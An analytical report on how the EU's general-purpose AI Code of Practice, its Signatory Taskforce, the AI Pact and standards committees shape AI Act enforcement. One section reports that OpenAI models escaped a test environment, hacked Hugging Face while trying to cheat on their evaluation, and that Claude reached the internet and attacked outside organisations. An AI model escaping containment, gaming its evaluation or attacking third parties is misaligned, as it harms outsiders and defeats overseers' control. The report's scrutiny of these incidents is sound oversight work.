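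Signatories of the Code may not proceed with a model whose risks they find unacceptable. The chairs took this idea from company policies, and although several of those companies have since retreated from it, signatories must still follow it. A signatory can get around the rule by loosening its definition of "acceptable", but it has to explain the new definition to the AI Office.

### Practice as a ceiling

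If a rule describes what leading companies already do, they can comply without changing anything and cite their compliance to resist demands for more. The Code's glossary gives this objection some support because it defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept as best, so academics and regulators have no part in deciding what qualifies. Several measures, including the one on safeguards against misuse, require only "appropriate" action, and best practice can count as appropriate if it suits the purpose. If the leading providers all adopted weak safeguards, each could cite the others' practice to argue that its own safeguards were appropriate.

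The Code is more demanding about testing and risk modelling than about safeguards. Testing and modelling methods must be at least "state of the art", meaning the forefront of research, governance and technology, which the glossary places beyond best practice. A provider that only matched its competitors would fall short if university researchers had published a better test. The risk that company practice limits what the Code requires is therefore greater for safeguards than for evaluations.

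The usual defence of relying on current practice is that untested requirements may fail. A compulsory test that nobody has tried could measure the wrong thing, and companies would then spend money on it while the real danger went unnoticed. This defence is more convincing on some subjects than others, and scores from Stelling and colleagues help to separate the cases. They calculated that a company adopting the best provision any of the twelve had on each point would score 54 per cent overall, three times the median. Drafters could therefore have demanded far more than most companies offered while asking only for what at least one company had already promised.

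This imaginary company would score 75 per cent on governance, where the drafters could also draw on decades of experience in other industries. The chairs therefore had little reason to leave governance requirements open as untested, and they mostly did not. The company would score only 39 per cent on analysing and evaluating risk. Nobody has a well-tested way to decide how much risk from an AI model is tolerable, or to contain a model that escapes human control. Leaving these points open was more reasonable, but it means that providers decide them for themselves.

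Defenders of the Code can also point out that independent experts wrote it, and that they included duties on audit, reporting and outside testers. Few companies had promised anything similar, and providers had objected to some of these duties. But the experts still had few examples to learn from. In the autumn of 2024 the chairs had four published frameworks, and they had to rely largely on the providers for anything else they wanted to know about how such policies worked in practice.

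A related objection is that the Code burdens rivals who manage risk differently, though it makes some allowance for them. The chairs wrote that alternative methods with equal or better results deserve recognition, and smaller companies may give less detail in their reports. A provider can also replace a listed security measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the substitution to the AI Office, while a company whose existing methods match the list has nothing to justify. Developers that release their weights openly have a harder problem, because they cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded or rely on monitoring how those people use it.

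The exemption from external evaluation favours established companies more directly. Any model on the market before the Code's publication can serve as the safe reference model if the provider knows it well enough and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The Code assumes that providers know their own models well enough, but a newcomer without an older model would need detailed information about someone else's, including its weights, which competitors with closed models are unlikely to share. Still, the exemption saves an established company money only on minor releases, not on a model that is clearly more capable than its last.

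## What signatories gained after the code was published

The final Code leaves many terms open, such as "appropriate" safeguards and "acceptable" risk, so someone still has to decide what they require. The Signatory Taskforce discusses how to apply the Code and, unlike the provider workshops, admits only companies that have signed it.

### The Taskforce's rules

The AI Office chairs the Taskforce and must call a meeting at least once a year. It can call more on its own initiative or when members ask. Joining is optional, and most signatories had joined by early February 2026 (Werner, 2026, *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*). The members included OpenAI, Google and Microsoft (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model developers see EU launch task force*). The AI Office published the rules of procedure and the member list in a document called the Vademecum.

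Taskforce members exchange views on how to apply the Code's commitments, discuss new research and hear what the AI Office expects of them. The Taskforce can also gather views from outsiders. Its most valuable right is probably to comment on guidance documents. Werner notes that these comments do not replace the AI Office's formal public consultations, so everyone else can still respond.

Members may still get two chances to comment where others get one. Suppose the AI Office is considering guidance on how long outside evaluators need to test a model. A member could explain in spring why four weeks would be too long or too short. A university might learn of the plan only when the consultation opens in summer, after the text has already taken the member's comments into account.

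The AI Office has promised to register the Taskforce's meetings and publish high-level summaries, subject to commercial confidentiality. EU competition law also limits what members can tell one another, because many of them are competitors and should not coordinate prices or release dates. Some confidentiality is reasonable, for example when a company describes a weakness in its security. But officials may find that kind of detail the most persuasive, and outsiders cannot challenge an argument that the summary leaves out.

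A seat on the Taskforce is a real privilege, but it is probably worth more to small signatories than to the largest ones, which already have several other ways to reach the Commission. Google, for example, had a private meeting with the Commission during the drafting. Pleias and Open Hippo, two of the lesser-known signatories, are likely to have fewer such opportunities. Meta has no seat because it refused to sign, but it can still answer consultations and ask officials for a meeting.

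### What the Taskforce discussed

The Taskforce's first meeting, on 30 January 2026, dealt with its own rules. On 13 March members discussed how to prevent models from producing infringing output and how to handle complaints, two subjects from the Copyright chapter. Authors and publishers have a direct interest in both, but they cannot be members because they do not provide models. They would have no vote, for instance, if the Taskforce considered letting providers take two months to answer a complaint. The AI Office could correct for this by inviting rightsholders to speak or by consulting them separately.

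The meeting on 27 March covered industry-wide forecasts of risk and scenarios for harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four specified risks. A risk scenario describes, step by step, how a harm could happen, and it largely determines what a provider tests. For example, a chatbot might gradually gain influence over a lonely user during months of conversation, or a political campaign might use a model to write millions of persuasive messages. A test of single messages could detect the second danger but miss the first.

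Companies can contribute a good deal here because they see how people use their models. They also have a reason to prefer scenarios that their models handle well. A company can forecast when its own models will become capable of something dangerous, but officials planning for the whole industry need forecasts from several companies. Pooling these forecasts would give the AI Office knowledge it could not easily get elsewhere. It could also reveal companies' release plans to their competitors, unless an independent party collected the figures and shared only the combined result.

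The fourth meeting took place on 17 July, sixteen days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The AI Office explained how information about how a model is used after release could supplement earlier tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. For example, a provider that tested a model mainly as a chatbot might find that thousands of customers use it to control other software.

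The AI Office also went through the Copyright chapter's measure on web crawlers, which CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* identifies as Measure 1.3. Signatories must publish information about their crawlers, how these follow robots.txt, and what else the company does to respect rightsholders' opt-outs. They must also offer rightsholders automatic notifications when the information changes. None of this loosened the Code, and if anything, the AI Office was reminding signatories of a duty that helps authors, who had lost the check on other parties' datasets during the drafting.

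### When a competitor releases an unsafe model

The most contentious subject in July was the "marginal-risk clause". This clause in a company's safety framework lets it reconsider its safeguards if a competitor releases an increasingly capable model that may be unsafe. The company argues that holding back its own model would then achieve little, because anyone who wanted the dangerous capability could get it from the competitor. Customers might also move to the less careful company, which would have more money to build its next model.

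Many small additions of risk can produce a large total. Suppose a company limits itself to 10 units of risk, and its new model would create 25 if it were the only one of its kind. The company's framework forbids release. Then a competitor releases a model that creates 30. Much of the danger from the first company's model already exists, so the company calculates that releasing it would add only 5 units, which is within the limit.

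If four more companies make the same calculation and all five add 5 each, the total rises from 30 to 55. Only the competitor that moved first added more than 10, yet the other five together have nearly doubled the risk. Each of the five also has a commercial reason to describe the competitor's model as dangerous and its own addition as small. If every framework contains such a clause, a single reckless release can loosen all of them.

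The AI Office told signatories that they should use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. This allows a company to relax a limit because of another company's conduct in some cases, which the AI Office could have ruled out entirely. It also restricts companies, which could otherwise have argued that competitors' releases are a normal part of the market and that each one triggers the clause. The effect of the restriction depends largely on what counts as exceptional. If a capable model without adequate safeguards comes out every few months, a company might claim an exception just as often.

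It is unclear whether signatories changed the AI Office's mind about any of this. CADE attributes the position on marginal-risk clauses to the AI Office and does not report what any company had asked for. If companies had wanted to use the clauses as they saw fit, the AI Office refused them. If the AI Office had originally planned to reject the clauses altogether, signatories won a significant exception. The AI Office's notes from before the meeting, or a company's written request, could show which happened.

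Signatories gained early knowledge of how the regulator thinks. A company that learned in July that the AI Office would tolerate marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional cases could rewrite its framework before enforcement began. Non-signatories could read a summary but could not ask what "exceptional" meant. Early knowledge helps a company comply with a rule even if it had no part in shaping it.

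### Guidance since the meetings

Any influence the Taskforce had on the AI Office's reading of the Code may show up in later guidance. On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret Commitment 8 of the Safety and Security chapter, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. The report's summary lists four roles that a provider must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and giving assurance that it is done properly. The report adds a detailed checklist for this measure, which it describes as most in need of clarification.

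Signatories have an interest in how demanding such a checklist is, because it could determine whether a company has to hire people or reorganise its management, or can just attach new titles to existing jobs. But according to its summary, the report bases its conclusions on the ordinary meaning of the Code's text, related law, the purpose of the measures and practice in other safety-critical industries. The summary does not mention the Taskforce, and none of the subjects known to have come up at the Taskforce's four meetings directly concerns Commitment 8.

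The report is therefore an example of interpretation with no visible connection to the Taskforce. Members could still have commented on a draft, because the rules allow it. Showing that they influenced the checklist would require the draft they saw, their comments and the final version. The July meeting ended with a discussion of how to organise future meetings, and the Commission does not appear to have published a summary of a fifth meeting.

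### How the Code can change

Signatories have a stronger position when the AI Office wants to change the Code, because they can choose whether to sign the new text. The Office can propose an update if the technology or the risks change, or if experience with the Act shows a need for one. It reviews the Code every two years, and the first review should come by the summer of 2027. The European Commission says it may propose a streamlined procedure for updates.

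A signatory can therefore refuse an update even if everyone else accepts it. The bargaining power this gives it depends on what happens to companies that refuse. For the invented company from the drafting stage, following the Code cost 60 and proving compliance another way cost 65, so it would accept an update that added 3 to the cost of following the Code but not one that added 10.

That calculation assumes that a company loses the benefits of the Code if it refuses the update. If it can keep its old signature and the benefits that go with it, it pays 60 by refusing and 63 by accepting. It would then have a reason to refuse any update that cost it anything. The European Commission's published answers do not make clear whether companies can do this. The Commission assesses whether a code is adequate, so it could presumably respond to companies that keep an old version by deciding that the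 old text is no longer adequate. European technical standards may also replace the Code before this becomes a serious problem.

The AI Office can avoid some of this bargaining by issuing guidance, which doesn't need signatories' agreement. It has reserved the right to clarify concepts relevant to the Code. It could not plausibly use a clarification to restore a dataset check that the drafters removed, but it could explain what makes a safeguard appropriate or a circumstance exceptional. Such explanations may matter as much to a company as a change in the text. Signatories may only comment on guidance, whereas each of them can decline to take part in a new version of the Code.

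### Why the list of signatories got shorter

The public list of companies that had signed the whole Code went from 26 names in August 2025 to 21 by September 2026. It had probably grown in between, because *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, a newsletter issue from when the Taskforce was set up, counted 29 signatories. Even if that figure included xAI, which signed only part of the Code, at least seven names have left the list since then.

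The European Commission gives no reason for the missing names. Some companies may have withdrawn. But the Commission names signatories only with their consent, so a company could have disappeared from the list while remaining a signatory. IDPC's *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, called the August 2025 version the full list so far, but a list that depends on consent may never have been complete. The Commission also says it updates the list as it confirms signatures. It may have removed companies that had merged or closed, or that turned out not to provide a GPAI model.

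If companies left because the Code was too much work, its privileges were not worth the effort to them. If the Commission was merely tidying up its list, the shorter list is no evidence of what signing is worth. Either way, the companies with the most to gain or lose have stayed. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and IBM were signatories when the Taskforce began and are still on the list.

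### Who else advises the AI Office

The Act also created two advisory bodies, the Advisory Forum and the Scientific Panel, that a company cannot enter by signing the Code.

| | Signatory Taskforce | Advisory Forum | Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Code signatories that choose to join | Commercial and non-commercial representatives | Independent experts serving in a personal capacity |
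| Chair | The AI Office | Two elected co-chairs, one for each side | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh |
| Start | First met on 30 January 2026 | First met on 19 June 2026 | Members appointed in June 2026 |
| Main work | Applying the Code | General advice on the Act | Scientific advice on enforcing the GPAI rules |

Through the Taskforce, signatories had a standing channel to the AI Office for nearly five months before the Forum and the Panel began work. Those two bodies were meant to provide broader and more independent advice. By the Forum's first meeting, the Taskforce had already met three times, and the Panel's members were only just taking up their posts. The AI Office was preparing to enforce the GPAI rules during those months, so early advice could have been especially useful to it.

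The balance has improved since then. At the Forum's second meeting, on 16 November, members adopted rules of procedure and elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera and Catarina Santos Nunes as co-chairs, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Lázaro Cabrera is deputy director of the European branch of CDT, which had objected when the Code's chairs removed discrimination from its list of risks. Santos Nunes works for Starkdata, a Portuguese company that sells predictive analytics, so the commercial co-chair did not go to a large model provider.

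The Forum's work is still less specific than the Taskforce's. The AI Office presented possible topics for the Forum's advice, and members split into groups to discuss either AI companions or AI agents. A campaign group gains less influence over the Code from a general discussion of agents than a company gains from discussing the wording of its own safety framework with the AI Office.

The Scientific Panel has had a more visible effect. Its members held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October and then contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* also describes detailed discussions on 23 November about work on evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

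This overlap with the Taskforce is useful. If companies propose a manipulation scenario that their own models would easily pass, the AI Office can now ask the Panel's members, who do not work for those companies, whether the scenario leaves out something important. The Panel had no members in March, when the Taskforce discussed those scenarios.

### The first information requests

When the Commission invited providers to sign the Code, it promised them "greater predictability and reduced administrative burden" (European Commission). These promises could not be fully tested until August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine GPAI providers. Before then, it could not treat signatories more leniently than other providers when deciding on penalties.

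Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers, describes supervision before August as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He is referring to how the AI Office treated providers in general, so his account suggests a gentle first year but not that signatories had an easier one than Meta.

On 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. In Mätzler's reading of the requests, the Office expected providers to have checked whether their models were general-purpose and posed systemic risk, prepared their documentation and appointed a representative. It also expected them to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, so that part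 of the burden depended on the model.

If the AI Office also measures non-signatories against the Code's chapters, what it says in the Taskforce affects companies outside the Taskforce. A strict reading of "appropriate" safeguards would make things harder for Meta as well as Google, but only Google could discuss it there. Signatories would therefore have a modest influence over competitors, even though the Code does not bind them.

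The requests to providers of the most advanced models covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, which draws on two speeches by Virkkunen. Taskforce members had heard the AI Office present on monitoring on 17 July, just over five weeks before the first requests, which may have helped them prepare better answers. But the first requests also asked about external evaluation, which had stayed in the Code despite companies' objections during the drafting. This suggests that the AI Office had not become more lenient about the Code's less popular parts.

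### OpenAI and Anthropic

The hardest test so far involves OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the Code's most prominent signatories. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The models had used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and were trying to cheat on their evaluation, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic said that its Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

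Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin, who cites Euronews. It asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment and security. In November it asked for more information, including about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Future of Life Institute).

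On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

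It is unclear whether the Act covers what happened. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it applies to models that escape from a test environment. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers these tests. But people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

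Signing may have weakened OpenAI's and Anthropic's position here, at least politically, because the Code includes commitments that apply while a model is still under development. A non-signatory could argue that the AI Office has no authority over its internal tests. OpenAI and Anthropic can make the same legal argument, since any fine would be for breaking the Act, not the Code, but they have already promised to manage risks from unreleased models.

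The Code's exact deadlines also make signatories easier to check. The Act's phrase "without undue delay" is open to interpretation, whereas the Code gives a signatory five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If a signatory takes nine days to report an incident covered by that deadline, officials can see that it has broken its commitment, while a non-signatory could still claim that the same delay was reasonable.

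### Has signing softened supervision?

These cases show that signing the Code does not protect a company from formal questions after a serious public incident. OpenAI's membership in the Taskforce did not protect it either. If the Commission opens investigations, two signatories will be among the first companies to face the full procedure.

The two signatories' cases do not show that signatories and non-signatories get equal treatment. A fair comparison would need a similar incident at a non-signatory such as Meta, to see whether the AI Office acted faster or asked for more. The two signatories had a chance to supply documents voluntarily before the formal requests arrived in October. Regulators normally begin this way, but the AI Office could be more patient at this stage with companies it trusts, and it promised signatories that kind of trust in return for being open about their methods.

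Softer treatment of signatories would be harder to see in routine supervision than after an incident such as a model hacking someone. Stan reports that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people when the enforcement powers began. A unit of that size cannot check every claim in every company's reports, so it has to choose which ones to check. The Commission has said that it may send non-signatories more requests because it knows less about how they comply. With so few staff, officials could end up mostly reading what signatories send them and spending their time investigating other companies.

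Whether that would be sensible or dangerous depends on how reliable signatories' reports are. The Future Society, Pour Demain and other organisations addressed this problem in an open letter to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, they argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify such declarations, for example on how much computing power a company used or how its model performed in tests. They also called for full enforcement of both the Act and the Code, up to fines and removing models from the market.

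The AI Office now relies somewhat less on companies' own reports. It has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, as Mätzler notes. An employee who knows that a safety report is false can now tell the AI Office directly, whether or not the employer signed the Code. Counting the AI Office's requests and its own tests for each provider of a systemic-risk model could show whether signatories face less scrutiny. Signatories with no public incidents would be the most informative cases, because the promised trust would affect them most.

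## How pledge feedback reached the amendment of the AI Act

While Code signatories can discuss how the AI Office interprets its rules, Pact signatories may have contributed to a change in the Act itself. The European Commission's *AI Pact pledgers' achievements* lists "Feedback on implementation informed Digital Omnibus proposal to simplify the AI Act" as one of the Pact's main achievements. The AI part of that proposal became the AI Omnibus, so this feedback is the most direct recorded link between a pledge scheme and binding law.

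The Commission says that feedback "informed" the amendment, but not whose feedback it used, which articles the feedback concerned or how much weight it gave that feedback. The feedback could have come from the roughly 230 organisations that signed pledges or from the roughly 3,200 members of the wider network. "Informed" could mean anything from a mention in a footnote to the removal of a legal duty.

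The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal, fills some of these gaps. According to Commission slides published by the Council of the European Union, it contains all the supporting analysis, so any Pact feedback that mattered should appear in it.

### What the amendment changed

Under the original Act, the duties for high-risk systems would have begun on 2 August 2026 for uses such as sorting CVs, and a year later for AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as surgical robots. Companies were meant to have harmonised standards by then, but the standards bodies missed their deadline of 31 August 2025. Many member states had also failed to name the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission therefore proposed that the duties start once standards, guidelines or similar help were available, or by a fixed date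 at the latest.

Business groups disagreed about this design. KIBV (2026), a German AI association, counted the conditional start among several "meaningful steps". FEDIL (2026), Luxembourg's industry federation, objected that rules tied to the uncertain arrival of standards could not give companies the stability they needed. The adopted law has fixed dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) specifies that the later date applies to systems built into regulated products. The delay is sixteen months for systems such as CV-sorting software and twelve for those such as surgical robots.

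The second change concerned AI literacy, one of the Pact's three core pledges. Since February 2025, Article 4 of the Act had required companies that provide or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025) compares this wording with the Commission's proposal, which would have removed the duty from companies and instead required the Commission and the member states to encourage training. According to Mondaq, amendments that Parliament published in February 2026 would have kept a duty on companies but made it more proportionate. Both versions would have required less of companies than the original. The final wording was up to Parliament and the Council, so feedback given in 2025 could at most have influenced the Commission's opening position.

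The amendment then moved quickly. The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026 and Parliament on 26 March, and the two reached a deal on 7 May (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Parliament approved the deal on 16 June. The Council gave its final approval at the end of June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amendment took effect six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun.

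At least one change made the Act stricter. The Council's position included a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Design requirements for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The ban, which also covers child sexual abuse material, became the Act's ninth prohibited practice and applies from December 2026.

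### What Pact signatories told the Commission

The Commission surveyed Pact signatories from 16 to 30 September 2025, about seven weeks before it published the proposal. It wanted evidence of compliance costs, which was scarce because most of the Act did not yet apply. It received 44 responses, from roughly a fifth of the signatories. About a quarter of the respondents had fewer than ten employees, and nearly half had more than 750. The Commission did not publish their names, so readers cannot tell whether Google or Microsoft answered.

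Pact members could also seek a place in a "reality check", the Commission's name for a small focus group, on 16 September. Officials advertised it through the Pact and two business-support networks, then chose about a dozen participants, including two civil society organisations. The table compares these two sources with the Commission's other consultations.

| Source of feedback, 2025 | Responses or participants | On late standards | On AI literacy |
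|---|---|---|---|
| Public consultation on AI strategy, April–June | 230 | Lack of standards and guidance was the main obstacle for companies developing AI | No complaint in the summary |
| Call for evidence on the whole Digital Omnibus, September–October | 512 | Most businesses wanted the high-risk duties delayed; almost all NGOs objected | No complaint in the summary |
| Panel of small and medium-sized firms, September–October | 106 | 18% had trouble getting standards, guidance or similar tools | Some wanted help with staff training |
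| Survey of Pact signatories, September | 44 | 52.5% named delays in standardisation | 54% of those who answered had extra costs because the duty was unclear |
| Reality check, 16 September | About 12 | Unclear standards were a substantial challenge | Participants wanted to know what level was "sufficient" |

Almost every source complained about standards, so the Pact added little new on that subject. But the complaints about AI literacy came almost entirely from the two sources connected with the Pact. If Pact feedback influenced the proposal, it most likely did so on Article 4, the literacy provision.

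However, the Commission did more than these companies are recorded as asking for. At the reality check, they wanted guidance on literacy and a clearer definition of "sufficient". The Commission could have provided both and kept the duty, but it proposed to remove the duty from companies, partly because, it said, the duty did not achieve its objective. The survey results it cites are about cost and uncertainty, so they cannot show whether employees had learned anything.

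On other subjects, too, signatories mostly wanted help with following the rules. Three quarters complained of ambiguous requirements and a lack of guidance. When the survey asked what the Commission could most usefully do, 72 per cent chose a single website with all the guidance and compliance tools. The Commission has since launched one, which required no change in the law.

### How 44 responses became millions of euros

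The survey most clearly affected the Commission's estimates of how much money the amendment would save. Signatories estimated how much more it would cost to comply with the high-risk duties without harmonised standards, and the Commission arrived at an average increase of 34 per cent. It does not show its working, but the following calculation gives the same result.

| Expected increase in cost | Share of respondents | Value used | Contribution to the average |
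|---|---|---|---|
| More than 80% | 20% | 80 | 16 |
| 50–80% | 13.3% | 65 | 8.7 |
| 20–50% | 26.7% | 35 | 9.3 |
| No figure given | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 34 |

If this reconstruction is right, the Commission counted companies that gave no figure as expecting no increase. That was cautious, because averaging only the others would have given about 57 per cent. But the sample was tiny, with no more than 44 responses, and these exact percentages are possible only if 15 or 30 companies answered the question. Nearly half of the 34 points would then have come from three or six companies respectively.

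The Commission used the 34 per cent, which was based on a few companies' forecasts, to estimate savings for the whole EU. It applied the figure to its own earlier estimate that the high-risk rules would cost companies €200 million to €600 million a year, including verification. This gave a saving of €68 million to €204 million a year from waiting for standards.

The literacy estimate depended less on the survey. About 36 per cent of respondents put their extra annual cost at up to €10,000, and another 17 per cent at between €10,000 and €50,000. The Commission reasoned that large companies were over-represented and that many firms would train their staff anyway, so it assumed an average of up to €1,000. It multiplied this by the roughly 222,750 EU companies with at least ten employees that use AI, which gave an estimated saving of €222.75 million a year. If the true average were €300, the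 saving would be about €67 million.

Together, the two changes account for about 98 per cent of the savings the Commission estimated for its AI Act amendments. Removing the literacy duty alone accounts for between half and three quarters. The Pact therefore mattered a good deal to the published case for the amendment, especially because the Commission had decided a full impact assessment was unnecessary. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, said the staff document was not a sufficient basis for the changes.

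### Would the Commission have acted anyway?

The high-risk delay would very probably have happened without the Pact. When the survey began, the standards were already late and companies had been campaigning for months. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE had led industry calls to simplify the Act since early 2025 and published detailed recommendations that June, according to its *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026). In July, the heads of dozens of European companies signed an open letter, *Stop the Clock*, asking for a two-year pause. They included the head of Mistral, which is not on the Pact list.

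When the proposal appeared, the European AI Forum also claimed success, welcoming the postponement as an answer to a long-standing demand. Businesses responding to the call for evidence had suggested anything from a one-year break from penalties to a postponement of up to 24 months. The Commission's summary of the Pact survey lists late standards as a problem but mentions no request for a delay. The explicit requests on record came through ordinary lobbying and open consultations.

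Governments also wanted change. EU leaders called for simpler rules at their summits in March, June and October 2025. The Commission had promised to cut companies' recurring administrative costs by €37.5 billion by the end of its term, and its *Digital package* presents the wider reform as a response to Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness. Over half of the Pact respondents worried about having too many different supervisors, and the Commission did propose a larger role for the AI Office. But many member states wanted the AI Office to take over more supervision because they lacked money and specialists, and businesses outside the Pact had asked for this too.

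The change to the literacy duty is harder to explain without the Pact, since so little of the other feedback mentioned that duty. But Parliament and the Council added the duty while negotiating the original Act. The Commission had not proposed it and so had not assessed what it would cost. Commission officials may have been glad of a reason to remove it.

In that case, the survey worked much as lobbying does in Hall and Deardorff's account, by helping officials who already agree with the lobbyists. Signatories gave the Commission figures it needed and could not easily get elsewhere. The Commission also wrote the multiple-choice survey, so it decided which problems and remedies respondents could pick. A draft of the proposal from before 16 September would be valuable evidence, because if it already removed the literacy duty from companies, the survey only helped to justify the decision.

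Several large companies and associations, especially from outside Europe, asked the Commission to revise the threshold at which it presumes that a model poses systemic risk, but the proposal did not include this change. No record connects Pact feedback to the removal of the Commission's power to give a code general validity, which matters more to GPAI providers than the literacy duty does.

### Real obstacles or a way to ask for less?

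On a favourable reading, the Pact was a useful trial run. A company that pledged in September 2024 to train its staff could start at once, and then discover that nobody could tell it whether a two-hour course was enough. One company at the reality check had spent €100,000 to €150,000 on literacy training, and another had been quoted €70,000 to €100,000. Regulators need to hear about such problems, and companies that have tried to comply are well placed to describe them. This would be expertise transfer if the Commission used the knowledge to make the duty work better.

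The less favourable reading is that the pledge scheme, meant to encourage early compliance, gave firms a way to ask for weaker rules. Signatories had promised to promote AI literacy, and the Commission then used their reported costs to argue that the law should not require it. The signatories had an interest in reporting high costs, and nobody appears to have audited their answers. The Commission discounted the literacy figures heavily, but it had no comparable survey of people who might benefit from the literacy duty, such as job applicants whose CVs an untrained employee sorts with AI.

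The consumer organisation BEUC made a similar complaint about the whole proposal in *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), arguing that the changes went well beyond targeted adjustments and lacked clear evidence or an impact assessment. In the call for evidence, NGOs had also opposed a delay, partly because it could discourage companies that were about to invest in compliance. A company that had prepared for August 2026 would have spent its money well before competitors that waited, so it had a reason to want the original date. However, late standards could still have made its preparations more expensive.

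How much the public lost is also in dispute. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels mainly bought itself time. That is a fair description for a software company that will face the same requirements sixteen months later, but less so for someone whom a biased CV-sorting program rejects in the meantime. The Commission acknowledged that the delay could postpone the Act's benefits for fundamental rights, but considered this proportionate because applying the rules without standards might be impractical or extremely costly.

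The favourable reading is stronger for the delay than for literacy. The standards were missing, and companies inside and outside the Pact said so. On literacy, companies had described a fixable problem, and the Commission proposed to drop their duty instead of fixing it. Signatories may not be to blame for that, since their recorded requests were mostly for clarity and the Commission may have decided on its own to go further. The full questionnaire and the individual answers would show whether any signatory had asked for the duty to be removed.

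## Who writes the technical standards

A committee called JTC 21 writes the standards whose absence helped to justify the delay, and a company can take part in it without signing a pledge. CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies whose members are national standards organisations, set up the committee in June 2021, more than three years before the first companies signed the AI Pact.

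### From request to Official Journal

The European Commission starts the process by requesting standards. It first did so for AI in May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, and issued an amended request in 2025, according to its February 2026 reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry. The amended request covers duties for high-risk systems, such as data governance, human oversight and quality management. Experts in JTC 21's working groups then write a draft. CEN and CENELEC open it to public comment, their national members vote on it, and the Commission checks the adopted text against the Act. If the text passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, which gives it legal effect.

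Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers, five of them from the AI Office. They attend meetings and explain the Act, but they do not vote or write any of the text. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that does not meet the Act's requirements, but it says it has no power to interfere with the technical content of one that does. Suppose two tests of a system's accuracy would both satisfy the Act, and one costs companies half as much as the other. JTC 21 would choose between them, and the Commission would have no grounds for rejecting either.

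### How a company gets a seat

Experts join JTC 21 through a national standards body, such as Germany's DIN or France's AFNOR. James Davenport of the University of Bath leads the working group that is drafting a standard on bias. In his slides, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, he told interested experts to ask their national body to nominate them, or to email him suggestions. He wrote "help welcomed" beside the section on measures of bias.

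National bodies charge membership fees, which large companies can easily afford. Camille Dornier, formerly of the consumer organisation BEUC, explains in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) that a company with offices in several countries can join several of these bodies. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Working groups decide by consensus, so seven colleagues can make one company's position look like agreement across Europe.

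The national bodies also hold the votes, so companies have a reason to win over national committees before a draft reaches the European one. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry made up more than half of the AI committees in France, the Netherlands and the UK, which still takes part in European standardisation. Only two of the UK committee's 89 members came from civil society. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. They had to present the position their national committee had agreed on, so Microsoft did not control those delegations' votes, but they could choose when to speak and how firmly to argue.

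Paid time to write may matter more than a seat on a committee. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. Experts typically pay their own travel costs. A large company can make standards work part of an engineer's job, whereas one person at a non-profit needed nine months just to get access to the documents.

Drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant, says companies submit their internal policies because a standard close to those policies is easier for them to follow. The Code's drafters worked from safety frameworks that some companies had publicly promised to follow, but in JTC 21 a company can supply a template without making such a promise.

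### Standards from outside Europe

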